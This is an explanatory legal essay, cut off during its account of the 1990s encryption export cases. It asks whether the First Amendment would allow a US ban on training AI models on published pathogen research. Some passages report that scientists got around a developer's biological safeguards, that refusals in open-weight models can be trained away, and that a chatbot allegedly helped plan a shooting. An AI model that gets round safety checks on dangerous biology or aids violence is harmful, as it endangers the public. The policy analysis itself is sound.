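# Can the US government ban AI training on published science? The First Amendment limits

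## The kind of law at issue and how a court would test it

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts have applied it to books, films, websites and, in some cases, computer code. AI developers train their models on enormous collections of text and data, including published science. A small part of that science describes how dangerous viruses spread and evade the immune system. Some biologists and policy researchers worry that a model trained partly on such work could help someone design a worse virus, and they want to limit what developers can use for training. It is unsettled whether the Constitution allows Congress to impose such a limit on papers that anyone may lawfully read.

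### How training works, and why a legislator might start with the data

A language model gets its abilities from training. It starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. The developer's software splits text into words or parts of words, converts each piece into numbers, and feeds the model a stretch of text. The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every piece that might come next. The software then scores the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually comes next. A probability of 0.2 gives an error of 1.61, and a probability of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39. The software calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next stretch of text.

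After training a model on trillions of words, the developer keeps the weights and can delete the text, and the model will still run. A model can sometimes reproduce passages that it processed many times, but the weights mostly capture patterns across the whole collection, so the model can respond usefully to a question that no single document answers. Biological models learn similarly from other kinds of sequences, such as DNA or the amino acids that make up proteins.

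A model's training data therefore affects what it can do. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence for viruses. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans), and the model was then poor at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect people. Some of the same authors later fine-tuned Evo 2 (trained the finished model further) on sequences from human-infecting viruses. It got better at predicting viral sequences that they had held back and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

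Data filtering, the removal of chosen material before training begins, seems to weaken a model in the area concerned. But Evo 2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it, and another group with the missing sequences could restore some of the ability by fine-tuning. One developer's decision to filter also doesn't bind other developers, so a legislator who takes the danger seriously has a reason to want a rule for everyone.

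The same legislator could regulate the finished model instead of its training, for instance by requiring it to refuse dangerous requests. But users can get around refusals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around the biological safeguards on its models, though it did not assert that they meant harm. Refusals are less reliable still in open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away and nobody can recall the copies. Bloomfield and colleagues see controls on data as a help to openness, because releasing a model's weights is less worrying if the riskiest material is hard to get.

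Their evidence leaves a gap here because the experiments concern databases of sequences and do not measure what a general chatbot would lose if it had never been trained on the journal articles. They also say they assume a close match between what a dataset contains and what a model learns to do with it. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without any laboratory data on what the mutations do. If models in general can do that, the categories would need revising.

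### A sample statute

An invented law makes the constitutional problem concrete. The sample statute reads:

> No one may train an AI model above a set size on listed research. Listed research means published papers and datasets that a federal agency has publicly listed because they link changes in a pathogen's genes to how it spreads or evades immunity.

The flat version contains only the ban, and a developer who breaks it faces a penalty afterwards. The licence version adds the clause "unless the agency has given permission first". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a similar scheme, "approval regulation", under which a developer would need government clearance before training or releasing a model, much as manufacturers need it for aircraft and drugs.

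Under either version, the papers stay in the journals, and virologists and AI company employees may still read, teach and quote them. The statute forbids one use of the papers, AI training, and selects the papers by subject. Most of the legal difficulty comes from the combination of these two features.

Scientists have asked for narrower controls than the sample statute, which covers work already in print. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to early genetic engineering. In their Biosecurity Data Level proposal, Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict newly created data before it becomes generally available to AI developers, and they caution governments against restricting access to data too readily.

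No known bill in Congress would ban training on published work because of its subject. As of November 2026, Congress had not enacted any broad regulatory scheme for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research mostly leaves purely computational work alone, including building models that could design new organisms, unless an "entity of concern" such as a hostile country is involved. One pending bill, S. 4069, would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help prepare biological datasets for use in AI.

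The closest thing to a training ban is the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in July 2025. It would let individuals sue anyone who trains a commercial generative model on their personal data, or on copyrighted material they created, without their express prior consent. They could recover the greatest of their actual losses, three times the developer's profits from the use, or $1,000, plus punitive damages. Unlike the sample statute, which applies to material on a particular subject, the bill bases liability on lack of consent. A scientist who wrote a paper on viral transmission might therefore have a claim, and so might a poet.

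Other bills concern disclosure. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena training records, and the CLEAR Act would make developers file a notice of the copyrighted works they used, according to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. Others target the trained system. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would give the federal government that power, and Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make such a ban permanent. State bills are harder to survey because there are so many. Federal and state lawmakers together proposed more than a thousand bills restricting the use of AI in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?*, so a state bill banning training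 could have gone unnoticed.

### The questions a court would take up

A judge reviewing the sample statute would first ask whether the First Amendment covers training at all. Many activities that involve words and ideas are not covered. The developer would have to show that training is, and commentators already disagree. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that a firm's selection of training data is a protected editorial choice, while Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

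If the First Amendment applies, the judge would next decide whether the statute is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the subject or message of what someone communicates. A law against posters about elections is content-based, while a law against posters larger than a door is content-neutral. The answer largely determines the level of scrutiny, which is how strong a justification the judge will require from the government. The U.S. Supreme Court set out three levels in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

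**Strict scrutiny** applies to content-based laws. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of achieving it. Few laws survive. The official summary issued with *Paxton*, which is not part of the opinion, describes the test as almost always fatal.

**Intermediate scrutiny** applies to content-neutral laws. The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government again has the burden of proof, but it need not show that it chose the least restrictive option.

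**Rational-basis review** is the minimum test for any law, and the only one that applies if the First Amendment does not. A judge upholds the law if they can conceive of a reasonable set of facts that would justify it. The challenger carries the burden, and the government may win without producing any evidence. Courts apply the same test to laws that restrict only unprotected speech. The categories of unprotected speech are few and long established. The Supreme Court has listed obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to a crime, and an ordinary virology paper belongs to none of them.

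The *Paxton* litigation shows how much the choice of test can affect the outcome. Three courts applied different tests to the same Texas law, which required websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors were adults. The federal trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that Texas could instead have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, because in its view the law burdened adults only incidentally, and upheld it by six votes to three.

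Intermediate scrutiny has a special form for laws that regulate conduct and affect speech only in passing. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David Paul O'Brien had burned his draft registration certificate on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse in March 1966, in front of a crowd that included FBI agents, to persuade others to oppose the war in Vietnam. Congress had made it a crime to destroy such a certificate knowingly. The Court refused to accept that "an apparently limitless variety of conduct" becomes speech whenever someone means to express an idea by it. It then assumed for the sake of argument that the burning had a communicative side, and upheld the conviction anyway. A law of this kind is valid, the Court held, if it passes four tests:

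1. Congress has the constitutional power to enact it.
2. It furthers an important or substantial government interest.
3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing free expression.
4. Its incidental restriction on speech is no greater than the interest requires.

The draft-card law passed these tests. Congress may raise armies, and the certificates helped the government run the draft by proving that a man had registered and reminding him to report a change of address. The ban applied whether a card was burned in private or before a crowd, so it did not depend on anyone's message. Later decisions have relaxed the fourth test to the wording used in *Paxton*, under which a law may burden more speech than necessary, but not substantially more.

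The sample statute is most likely to fail the third test. The government would argue that it wants to prevent pandemics and does not object to what any paper says. The developer would respond that an agency can compile the list only by looking at what each paper is about. Inconsistent doctrine could also help the government. When a law mainly regulates non-expressive conduct and burdens speech only incidentally, the Supreme Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a standard close to rational-basis review, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) observed.

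A licensing requirement could also be a prior restraint, which is an order or licensing rule that stops communication before it happens. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties imposed afterwards. A judge who thought training was a form of communication, or a necessary step towards one, would ask what limits the agency's power to refuse a licence. A flat ban mostly avoids this problem because nobody has to ask permission.

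Finally, the judge would assess fit, or how well the ban's means match its end. This would require evidence of whether the ban would make dangerous models less likely, how much harmless research it would catch, and whether a rule that restricted speech less would work as well. How closely the judge examines fit depends on the level of scrutiny already chosen. Courts do not always follow these steps in order, and a judge may skip a hard one by assuming the answer, as the Court did with O'Brien's claim that his protest was speech.

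### Who could sue, and how much of the law they could attack

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury, present or imminent, that the law causes and a ruling could cure. A company with firm plans to train a large model on listed research would qualify most easily, and it could sue without first breaking the law if it faced a credible threat of enforcement. A university laboratory building a large model for vaccine design would be in the same position, and a trade association could sue for its members. In *Paxton*, a trade association, several website companies and a performer sued soon after Texas passed its law. A developer that had already trained its model could raise the First Amendment as a defence, as O'Brien did at his trial.

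Authors and publishers whose papers are listed have a weaker case, because anyone may still read their work. They would have to argue that losing one kind of use injures them. People who want to put questions to a model trained on the papers would have to rely on a right to receive information and show that the ban deprives them of something.

A plaintiff must also choose how much of the statute to attack. A facial challenge attacks the whole law, and a plaintiff who wins one can stop enforcement against everyone. An as-applied challenge concerns only the law's effect on the plaintiff. O'Brien tried both and lost both. Facial challenges have become harder to win in recent years. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent cases over two state social media laws back to the lower courts because the plaintiffs had attacked the laws as a whole without working through their many applications,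 as the America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* recounts. An as-applied challenge fared better in March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor in Colorado, challenged the state's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors as it applied to her talk therapy. The justices held, eight to one, that the lower court should have used strict scrutiny because the ban discriminated against her based on the views she expressed, according to SCOTUSblog.

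Anyone challenging the sample statute would face the same choice. On a facial challenge, the court would have to consider the vaccine laboratory together with others the ban covers, such as a chatbot company and a contractor working for a foreign army, and the government's case is much stronger against the contractor. If the laboratory sued only for itself, it could keep the court focused on its own project, but the ban would still bind everyone else if it won.

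| Question for the court | What hangs on the answer for the sample statute |
|---|---|
| Does the First Amendment cover training? | If it does not, and no reader's or author's rights are at stake, the ban gets rational-basis review and almost certainly stands. |
| Is the ban content-based? | If the list makes it so, strict scrutiny follows. If a judge sees a rule about conduct, the *O'Brien* test or something milder applies. |
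| Which level of scrutiny applies? | It fixes who must prove what, from a compelling interest and the least restrictive means down to any conceivable reason. |
| Is it a prior restraint? | The licence version could fall on this ground even if the flat version survives. |
| Does the ban fit its purpose? | Under strict scrutiny, one equally effective and less restrictive rule is enough to defeat it. |
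| Is the challenge facial or as-applied? | A facial win can end the ban for everyone. An as-applied win frees only the plaintiff. |

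## Whether training a model is protected by the First Amendment

A developer who challenges the sample statute as a restriction on speech must first show coverage, meaning that the First Amendment applies to the banned activity. The statute bans only training a large model on listed papers. It does not stop a developer from releasing a model's weights or letting the public question the model, provided nobody trained it on listed research.

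Hardly anyone has written about whether the First Amendment protects training itself. Lawyers have mostly argued about whether a company has a right to publish a model's weights and whether a chatbot's answers are speech, because export controls, state safety bills and lawsuits over chatbots raised those questions first. Some of their arguments apply equally well to training, but others are weaker there.

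### Training as research

Courts already protect some non-speech acts because people need to do them in order to speak. The closest precedent for training may be *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Four professors and a news publisher wanted to learn whether housing and job websites discriminate by race or sex. They planned to create fake profiles and use scraping software, which records what a website displays. Many of the sites' terms of service forbade this, and the plaintiffs feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law.

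Judge John Bates held that scraping "plausibly falls within the ambit of the First Amendment". Several appeals courts had recognised a right to record matters of public interest, often in cases about people filming the police. Bates thought using a scraper was like using a tape recorder instead of taking notes by hand. He also cited the Supreme Court's remark, in a case about violent video games, that it makes no difference whether a law regulates creating, distributing or consuming speech.

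The government replied that nobody has a right to gather information by any means they like. It relied on *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), in which the Supreme Court let the State Department refuse a man a passport for travel to Cuba, and *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), in which the justices denied reporters special access to a jail. Bates found these cases irrelevant because the professors wanted to avoid prosecution for "obtaining or using" information that the public could already see, and were not asking anyone for access.

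A developer training on published papers could make much the same argument, and the word "using" would help. But Bates was considering a law that might have stopped the professors from collecting their data. The sample statute lets a developer collect everything and forbids a particular calculation on the copies. If Congress similarly let economists download employment figures but made it a crime to run a regression on them, a judge would probably see a restriction on inquiry. It is harder to say whether training a commercial chatbot resembles running a regression.

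*Sandvig* is also weak authority. To let the plaintiffs sue at that early stage, Bates needed to find only that their plans were arguably affected with a constitutional interest. He ended the case in 2020 by holding that the anti-hacking law does not cover breaches of a consumer website's terms alone, so he did not decide the constitutional question, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported. He also stressed that the information was public. He wrote that nobody has a First Amendment right to break through a news site's paywall, and the same would presumably go for a journal's, though a developer who subscribes to the journal does not break through its paywall.

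In 1977, the law professor John Robertson argued more broadly that the First Amendment must protect research as a step towards publication, because the freedom to publish findings would be worth little if the government could stop scientists from making any. In his view, the government may regulate how scientists work, for example to protect the subjects of an experiment, but it may not forbid an inquiry because it fears the knowledge that would result. The Supreme Court has never squarely adopted this right to research.

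Robertson's distinction creates problems for both sides. The agency lists papers because of what they reveal, which looks like fear of knowledge. But the government could say that it fears the trained model, as it might fear a virus that a laboratory had made more transmissible. A virologist can't avoid biosafety rules by promising to write up the results. If a model that can design viruses is more like the virus than the write-up, the ban regulates a dangerous method.

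Either way, this line of argument helps a university more than a company. Suppose a vaccine laboratory trains a model to learn which mutations let a virus escape immunity, and its scientists publish what they find. The training leads to human speech in a direct and familiar way. A company building a general chatbot usually has no plans to publish anything about viruses, so the speech would have to be the model itself or its answers. Mark and Scher draw a similar line for AI research in general. They expect the First Amendment to protect academic work, and probably commercial work too, though perhaps less strongly.

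### Choosing data as an editor would

A company has a more promising argument in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited large social media platforms' freedom to remove users' posts or show them less prominently. The Supreme Court sent the cases back, and a majority explained how the lower courts should think about a platform's main feed. The majority said that someone who decides what to include in or leave out of a compilation of other people's speech is engaged in expression. The Court had previously said this of newspapers, cable operators and the organisers of a parade.

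Barthold applies the rule to AI companies. A developer chooses the training texts, and the model's answers tend to reflect the range of views in them. A model trained on a skewed collection will repeat its slant, which is why, he writes, the Chinese authorities vet the data for Chinese systems. He concludes that a government that dictates what goes into a model is regulating speech, even if it says it is regulating conduct. Elsewhere in the paper he allows that a state may regulate an AI company's "data practices", but he evidently doesn't mean the choice of texts.

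This argument fits the sample statute better than any other, because the statute orders developers to leave certain works out of a collection and picks those works by subject. But the public never sees the collection, whereas a newspaper's readers see its articles and a parade's spectators see its marchers. A developer can delete its training data as soon as training ends, and the public will use only the model. The data are more like an encyclopaedia editor's private library. The government surely could not tell the editor which books to own, but that is partly because the editor reads them, and people have a right to read.

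Selecting training data may also involve little expressive choice. Developers remove duplicates and spam, and they adjust the share of computer code to make the model better at programming. A chemist chooses reagents just as carefully without expressing anything. Evo 2's developers deliberately selected by subject matter when they left out some viruses, but they did so for safety, not to convey a view.

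Barthold answers with the parade case, *Hurley* (1995). The organisers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade had let almost anyone march, and the Court still protected their decision to exclude one group. An editor can therefore combine many voices without polishing each one and still be protected. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, was more cautious at a briefing that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held in September. She said that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it isn't, and that the difficulty is telling which is which.

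*Moody* may not support Barthold's argument as fully as he would like. He concedes that the passage on editing was not strictly necessary to the ruling. The majority also said that it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to how users behave online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform uses a language model to decide which posts are hateful and remove them. Barthold considers this the wrong question. He points out that Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and that no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves.

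Barrett's question weakens a First Amendment claim about training less than one about a chatbot's answers. Software generates the answers, but people often decide which sources go into the training data, and the sample statute overrides that decision. A developer who deliberately included virology papers would have a better claim than one whose software collected the whole internet. This result is uncomfortable because it gives more protection to the developer who knew what the papers contained.

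### The model as speech

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that the model itself deserves protection. He separates the algorithms in an AI system from the weights. An algorithm tells a machine how to do something, and courts give such instructions only moderate protection. The weights of a language model are data that represent a large body of human speech. He argues that if the texts are speech and choosing them is expression, the model deserves at least as much protection as the texts and their selection. He would apply strict scrutiny to laws on creating such models as well as distributing them. If he is right, training is covered, because it is how developers create the model.

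Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read model weights by comparing them to the pits on a compact disc, which also need a machine to decode them. But a disc plays back a recording that somebody made, while a language model produces an endless variety of texts that nobody wrote. Paradis accepts that language models are far more abstract than a disc and generally don't convey distinct ideas, but says existing doctrine gives no reason why this should matter. Courts protect music, for example, even though a melody has no literal meaning. He also argues that weights carry a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's.

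The claim that training a model is protected because the training data is speech seems too strong. An engineer might train a hearing aid's noise filter entirely on recordings of people talking, but that would not make the hearing aid speech. Protection must also depend on the finished product, and a chatbot presumably qualifies because it produces language.

Paradis also limits the argument to language models. He assumes that a model of protein folding gets whatever protection scientific data get. The sample statute covers datasets as well as papers, and the best evidence that training data affect dangerous abilities comes from biological models trained on sequences. His theory gives a chatbot company a clear claim to protection and a vaccine laboratory a doubtful one, while the argument from research does the reverse.

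*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, by Doğa Özden, then a law student at Cornell, defends training as expression without relying on the model's weights or answers. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued the federal government for labelling it a supply chain risk after it refused to supply models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Özden suggested an extra argument based on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. Anthropic trains Claude on a long document that sets out the company's values. According to Özden, the staff must judge how often the model should revise its own responses, whether it refuses too much, and when to stop before it gets preachy. Özden argues that instilling values in this way is expressive.

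That reasoning doesn't apply easily to virology papers, because a company that trains a model on them wants it to know some biology and isn't expressing values. But Özden does show why it matters that the sample statute regulates training. Suppose one law forbids anyone to train a civilian robot to kill, and another forbids civilian robots to kill. A manufacturer could obey the second law by adding a mechanical safety device, without changing the training. Özden would apply strict scrutiny to the first law and thinks the second would avoid it. Like the first law, the sample statute regulates training, so a developer can't comply by adding a filter that stops the finished model from discussing pathogens.

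### The case that training is conduct

Those who argue that the First Amendment doesn't cover training can start from the rule that conduct is not speech merely because it relates to speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools wanted to keep military recruiters away to protest the armed forces' exclusion of openly gay people, but Congress had made federal funding depend on equal access for recruiters. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It observed that someone who saw recruiters interviewing students away from the law school could not tell whether the school was protesting, had run out of rooms, or was doing what the recruiters preferred. The Court reasoned that the protest was intelligible only because the schools explained it, and that explaining conduct doesn't turn it into speech.

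Training looks even less like a message. A visitor to a data centre would see only servers running and could not tell whether they were processing virology papers or recipes. Once an engineer has started the run, software repeats the calculations described earlier billions of times without further human judgement. *FAIR* is close to a complete answer to a developer's claim that training is expressive in itself.

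The argument that training is mechanical is a weaker answer to the claim that training is a step in making speech, because printing presses and cameras are mechanical too. Barthold told the congressional briefing that a government can't escape the First Amendment by taxing a newspaper's ink and paper instead of its articles. The Supreme Court struck down such a tax in 1983, in a case brought by the *Minneapolis Star*, even though ink conveys nothing by itself. The Court objected because the state had singled out the press for a special tax and designed it so that a few large papers paid nearly all of it. Newspapers still have to obey laws that apply to everyone, such as fire codes. The sample statute is closer to the ink tax than to a fire code, since it applies only to AI training and only to certain subjects. But the comparison works only if what the developer makes is speech, as a newspaper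 is.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, denies that making a model's weights is speech. He wrote *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) in response to possible export controls. In the 1990s, some courts protected encryption software because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. Weights, by contrast, are billions of numbers that even an expert can't interpret by looking at them, and they exist to make a computer do something. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Handing someone a lock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but it still isn't speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats sharing weights as conduct because weights are mainly functional.

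Much of this does not apply to the sample statute, which lets developers share any weights made without listed research. The material the statute does restrict is readable. Scientists wrote the papers for other people to read, and an agency must read them to compile its list. Rozenshtein's narrower point still applies, which is that developers are not writing something when they train a model, because weights are not writing.

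He also concedes that export controls on model weights might violate users' rights. The government could not ban the sale of a video game, he says, even if the file that runs on the console is not speech, because people have a right to play the game. He thinks the problem is small in practice, since most people use ChatGPT and similar services over the internet and never need the weights. The problem is larger for a ban on training, because if no large model may learn from the listed papers, no online service can offer one that has.

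Mark and Scher take a position in between. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them in languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, for much the same reasons Rozenshtein gives. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design is partly expressive but whose lift shafts and fire exits don't gain protection from being in the same building. They admit that a critic could find the parts of a language model harder to separate, because its function is to produce language.

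The sample statute falls between their two categories. It lets a developer publish, lecture on and sell its training code, but not run that code on certain papers. A cookbook is speech, but cooking from it generally isn't, and Mark and Scher would probably say the same of training a large language model (LLM): "Under the hood, LLM development is not an expressive endeavor." They had mainly the weights in mind, though, not the selection of texts. Their view therefore doesn't help the developer argue that the computation is speech, and it leaves the editorial argument about selecting texts largely unanswered.

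### How far the arguments about answers carry over

In the Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, defended a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They argue that a general chatbot is built to say almost anything, including things its makers have never thought about. ChatGPT can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, which nobody at OpenAI is likely to know, and it can call Paul the best Beatle even if everyone at the company prefers another. They conclude that such answers are not communications from one human being to another. Salib develops the point in a law review article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*.

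Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a language model's output is not speech because the model predicts likely words without meaning anything by them, so there is no speaker. They conclude that users have at most a weak right to receive the output. They say that no binding American decision has protected speech produced without significant and intentional human involvement. As an example, they cite a 1983 case in which the owners of Blackie, a talking cat, claimed that a city had infringed his freedom of speech. A federal appeals court declined to hear that claim, partly because Blackie was not a person.

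If they are right that a chatbot's answers are not speech, the company's argument that training is protected also weakens. It can no longer compare its training data to a newspaper's ink, because the data would not be used to produce speech. Its claim to be an editor is weaker too, since an editor normally produces something for an audience.

This argument does not affect the vaccine laboratory, because its scientists write their own papers, and those papers are speech whether or not the model's predictions are. It also does not affect the human decision about which texts to use. Atkinson and his co-authors apply the argument only to general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and they accept that protection becomes more likely the more closely a developer directs what a model produces. On that reasoning, a company that trained a specialised model to explain research on viral transmission might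 have a better claim than the maker of a general chatbot, even though the statute's drafters would fear the specialised model most.

Winning the argument about answers would not settle the matter for developers either. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model, because the model amplifies human speech. But under the sample statute, a novelist could still write about viruses, with or without a chatbot, and would lose only some of the information the chatbot could have provided about them. To treat that loss as a restriction on speech, a court would have to accept that people have a right to a well-informed tool, or to the information it would have given them.

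If the First Amendment did not cover training at all, Congress could forbid training on papers that criticise the president's health policy, and the law would need only a conceivable rational purpose to survive. Özden imagines a "Patriotic AI Act" that requires every model to support the current administration, and thinks that strict scrutiny, despite its drawbacks, is better than no protection against such a law. Even Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who oppose broad coverage, agree in their Lawfare essay that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. They regard general AI systems as tools, sometimes for expression and sometimes for other purposes such as designing proteins, and say that the First Amendment gives tools for expression some protection, though less than it gives speech.

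That concession makes it hard to defend the view that the First Amendment doesn't cover training at all. Nearly everyone agrees that some restrictions on what a model may learn or say would violate the First Amendment, but they disagree about whether a restriction aimed at physical danger would. A judge who took this approach would focus more on why the government wants to restrict training than on what training is.

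### What courts have said

No court appears to have ruled on a law that forbids training on particular material. The best-known decision on AI and speech, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a chatbot's answers. A mother sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, took his own life. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in central Florida largely refused the company's request to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

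Conway, quoted by Courthouse News, faulted the company for not explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech. The company had compared its chatbots to other protected media, and Conway wanted to know how they were similar. She said she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But she also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output, according to WUFT (2025), a Florida public broadcaster. A developer fighting the sample statute could use that holding even if it lost on whether the output is speech.

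Conway drew on Barrett's opinion in *Moody*. The free-speech group FIRE called that reliance misplaced in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) and urged an immediate appeal. The case later settled, according to Barthold, so it produced no final judgment on the question. Conway's order does not bind other judges, and its wording leaves room for a different result if a company has better evidence about how people shape a model. That evidence would probably include how the company chose its training data.

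Other judges have taken up Barrett's question, most of them in cases about social media. Barthold lists a 2025 decision from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and one from a North Carolina business court, and he thinks both read too much into her question. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose went further and held that the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) calls the ruling badly wrong. If the ruling survives, developers will find it harder to argue that *Moody* protects every automated decision about content. They could still argue that leaving a paper out of the training data resembles blocking it, and that a right to leave papers out means little without a right to put them in.

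Judges are still working out whether the First Amendment protects chatbots' answers. In October 2026, a widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University was arguing in federal court that the amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

The litigation closest to training data concerns disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law, partly on First Amendment grounds. A federal trial judge refused to block it in March, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).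 PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, filed a brief in July arguing that the public needs more openness about how companies build these systems, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

The speech at stake in that case is the summary the company must write. California lets xAI train on any data it chooses and requires it only to describe the data afterwards. The Ninth Circuit can therefore decide the appeal without ruling on whether training itself is protected.

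## What the cryptography export cases decided

No court has ruled on a training ban, so lawyers argue from older disputes about software, most often those over encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to send encryption software abroad. Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each sued, arguing that the rules restricted their speech. The courts decided less than the common summary, "code is speech", suggests. Karn lost, and Bernstein won an opinion that no longer has any legal force. In Junger's case, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not rule that the export rules were invalid.

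### Software on the Munitions List

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Mostly governments and armies worked on it until the last decades of the twentieth century, when university mathematicians and companies took it up. American intelligence agencies intercept foreign communications, and officials feared that these would become harder to read if good encryption software spread abroad.

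Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled exports of cryptographic software under the Arms Export Control Act, which let the President draw up a Munitions List of items that nobody could export without permission. Besides cryptographic software, the list covered tanks, body armour and radar, as Judge Charles Richey (1996) set out in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Anyone unsure about an item could ask the department to classify it. Richey held that Congress had barred the courts from reviewing the department's classification, except on constitutional grounds.

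In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which licenses exports of civilian goods and technology. Exporting encryption still required a licence. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) described the rules in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. "Export" included posting encryption software on a website without adequate precautions against transfers abroad, and showing the software to a foreign national inside the United States. Officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had ninety days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

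Both departments' rules did not restrict most published information. The State Department did not control information in the "public domain", meaning information that was published and generally available to the public. The Commerce Department exempted software that was publicly available or that came from fundamental research or teaching. It did not extend these exemptions to encryption software. It let people export encryption code printed on paper, but reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could easily read.

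### Karn's book and Karn's disk

In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with printed source code for several encryption methods. The department said the book was outside its control. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same code. The department classified the disk as a defence article and rejected Karn's two internal appeals.

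Karn lost in court as well. Richey, a federal trial judge in Washington, assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered the code and the programmers' comments in it. He found that the government had restricted the disk because it worried that machine-readable code would help foreign intelligence targets hide their messages, not because it objected to the ideas. He therefore considered the rule content-neutral and applied the *O'Brien* test from the draft-card case.

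Karn argued that the control achieved nothing, because foreigners could get the code from the book or the internet and the National Security Agency could already break some of the methods. Richey declined to consider this argument because he saw it as a dispute with the President's foreign policy, which he thought judges should not second-guess. He also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code to encrypt anything took more time and effort.

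Control over encryption exports passed to the Commerce Department while Karn's appeal was pending, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court. As a result, no higher court adopted Richey's reasoning.

### Bernstein's victory and what became of it

Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper, in source code and in a set of English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

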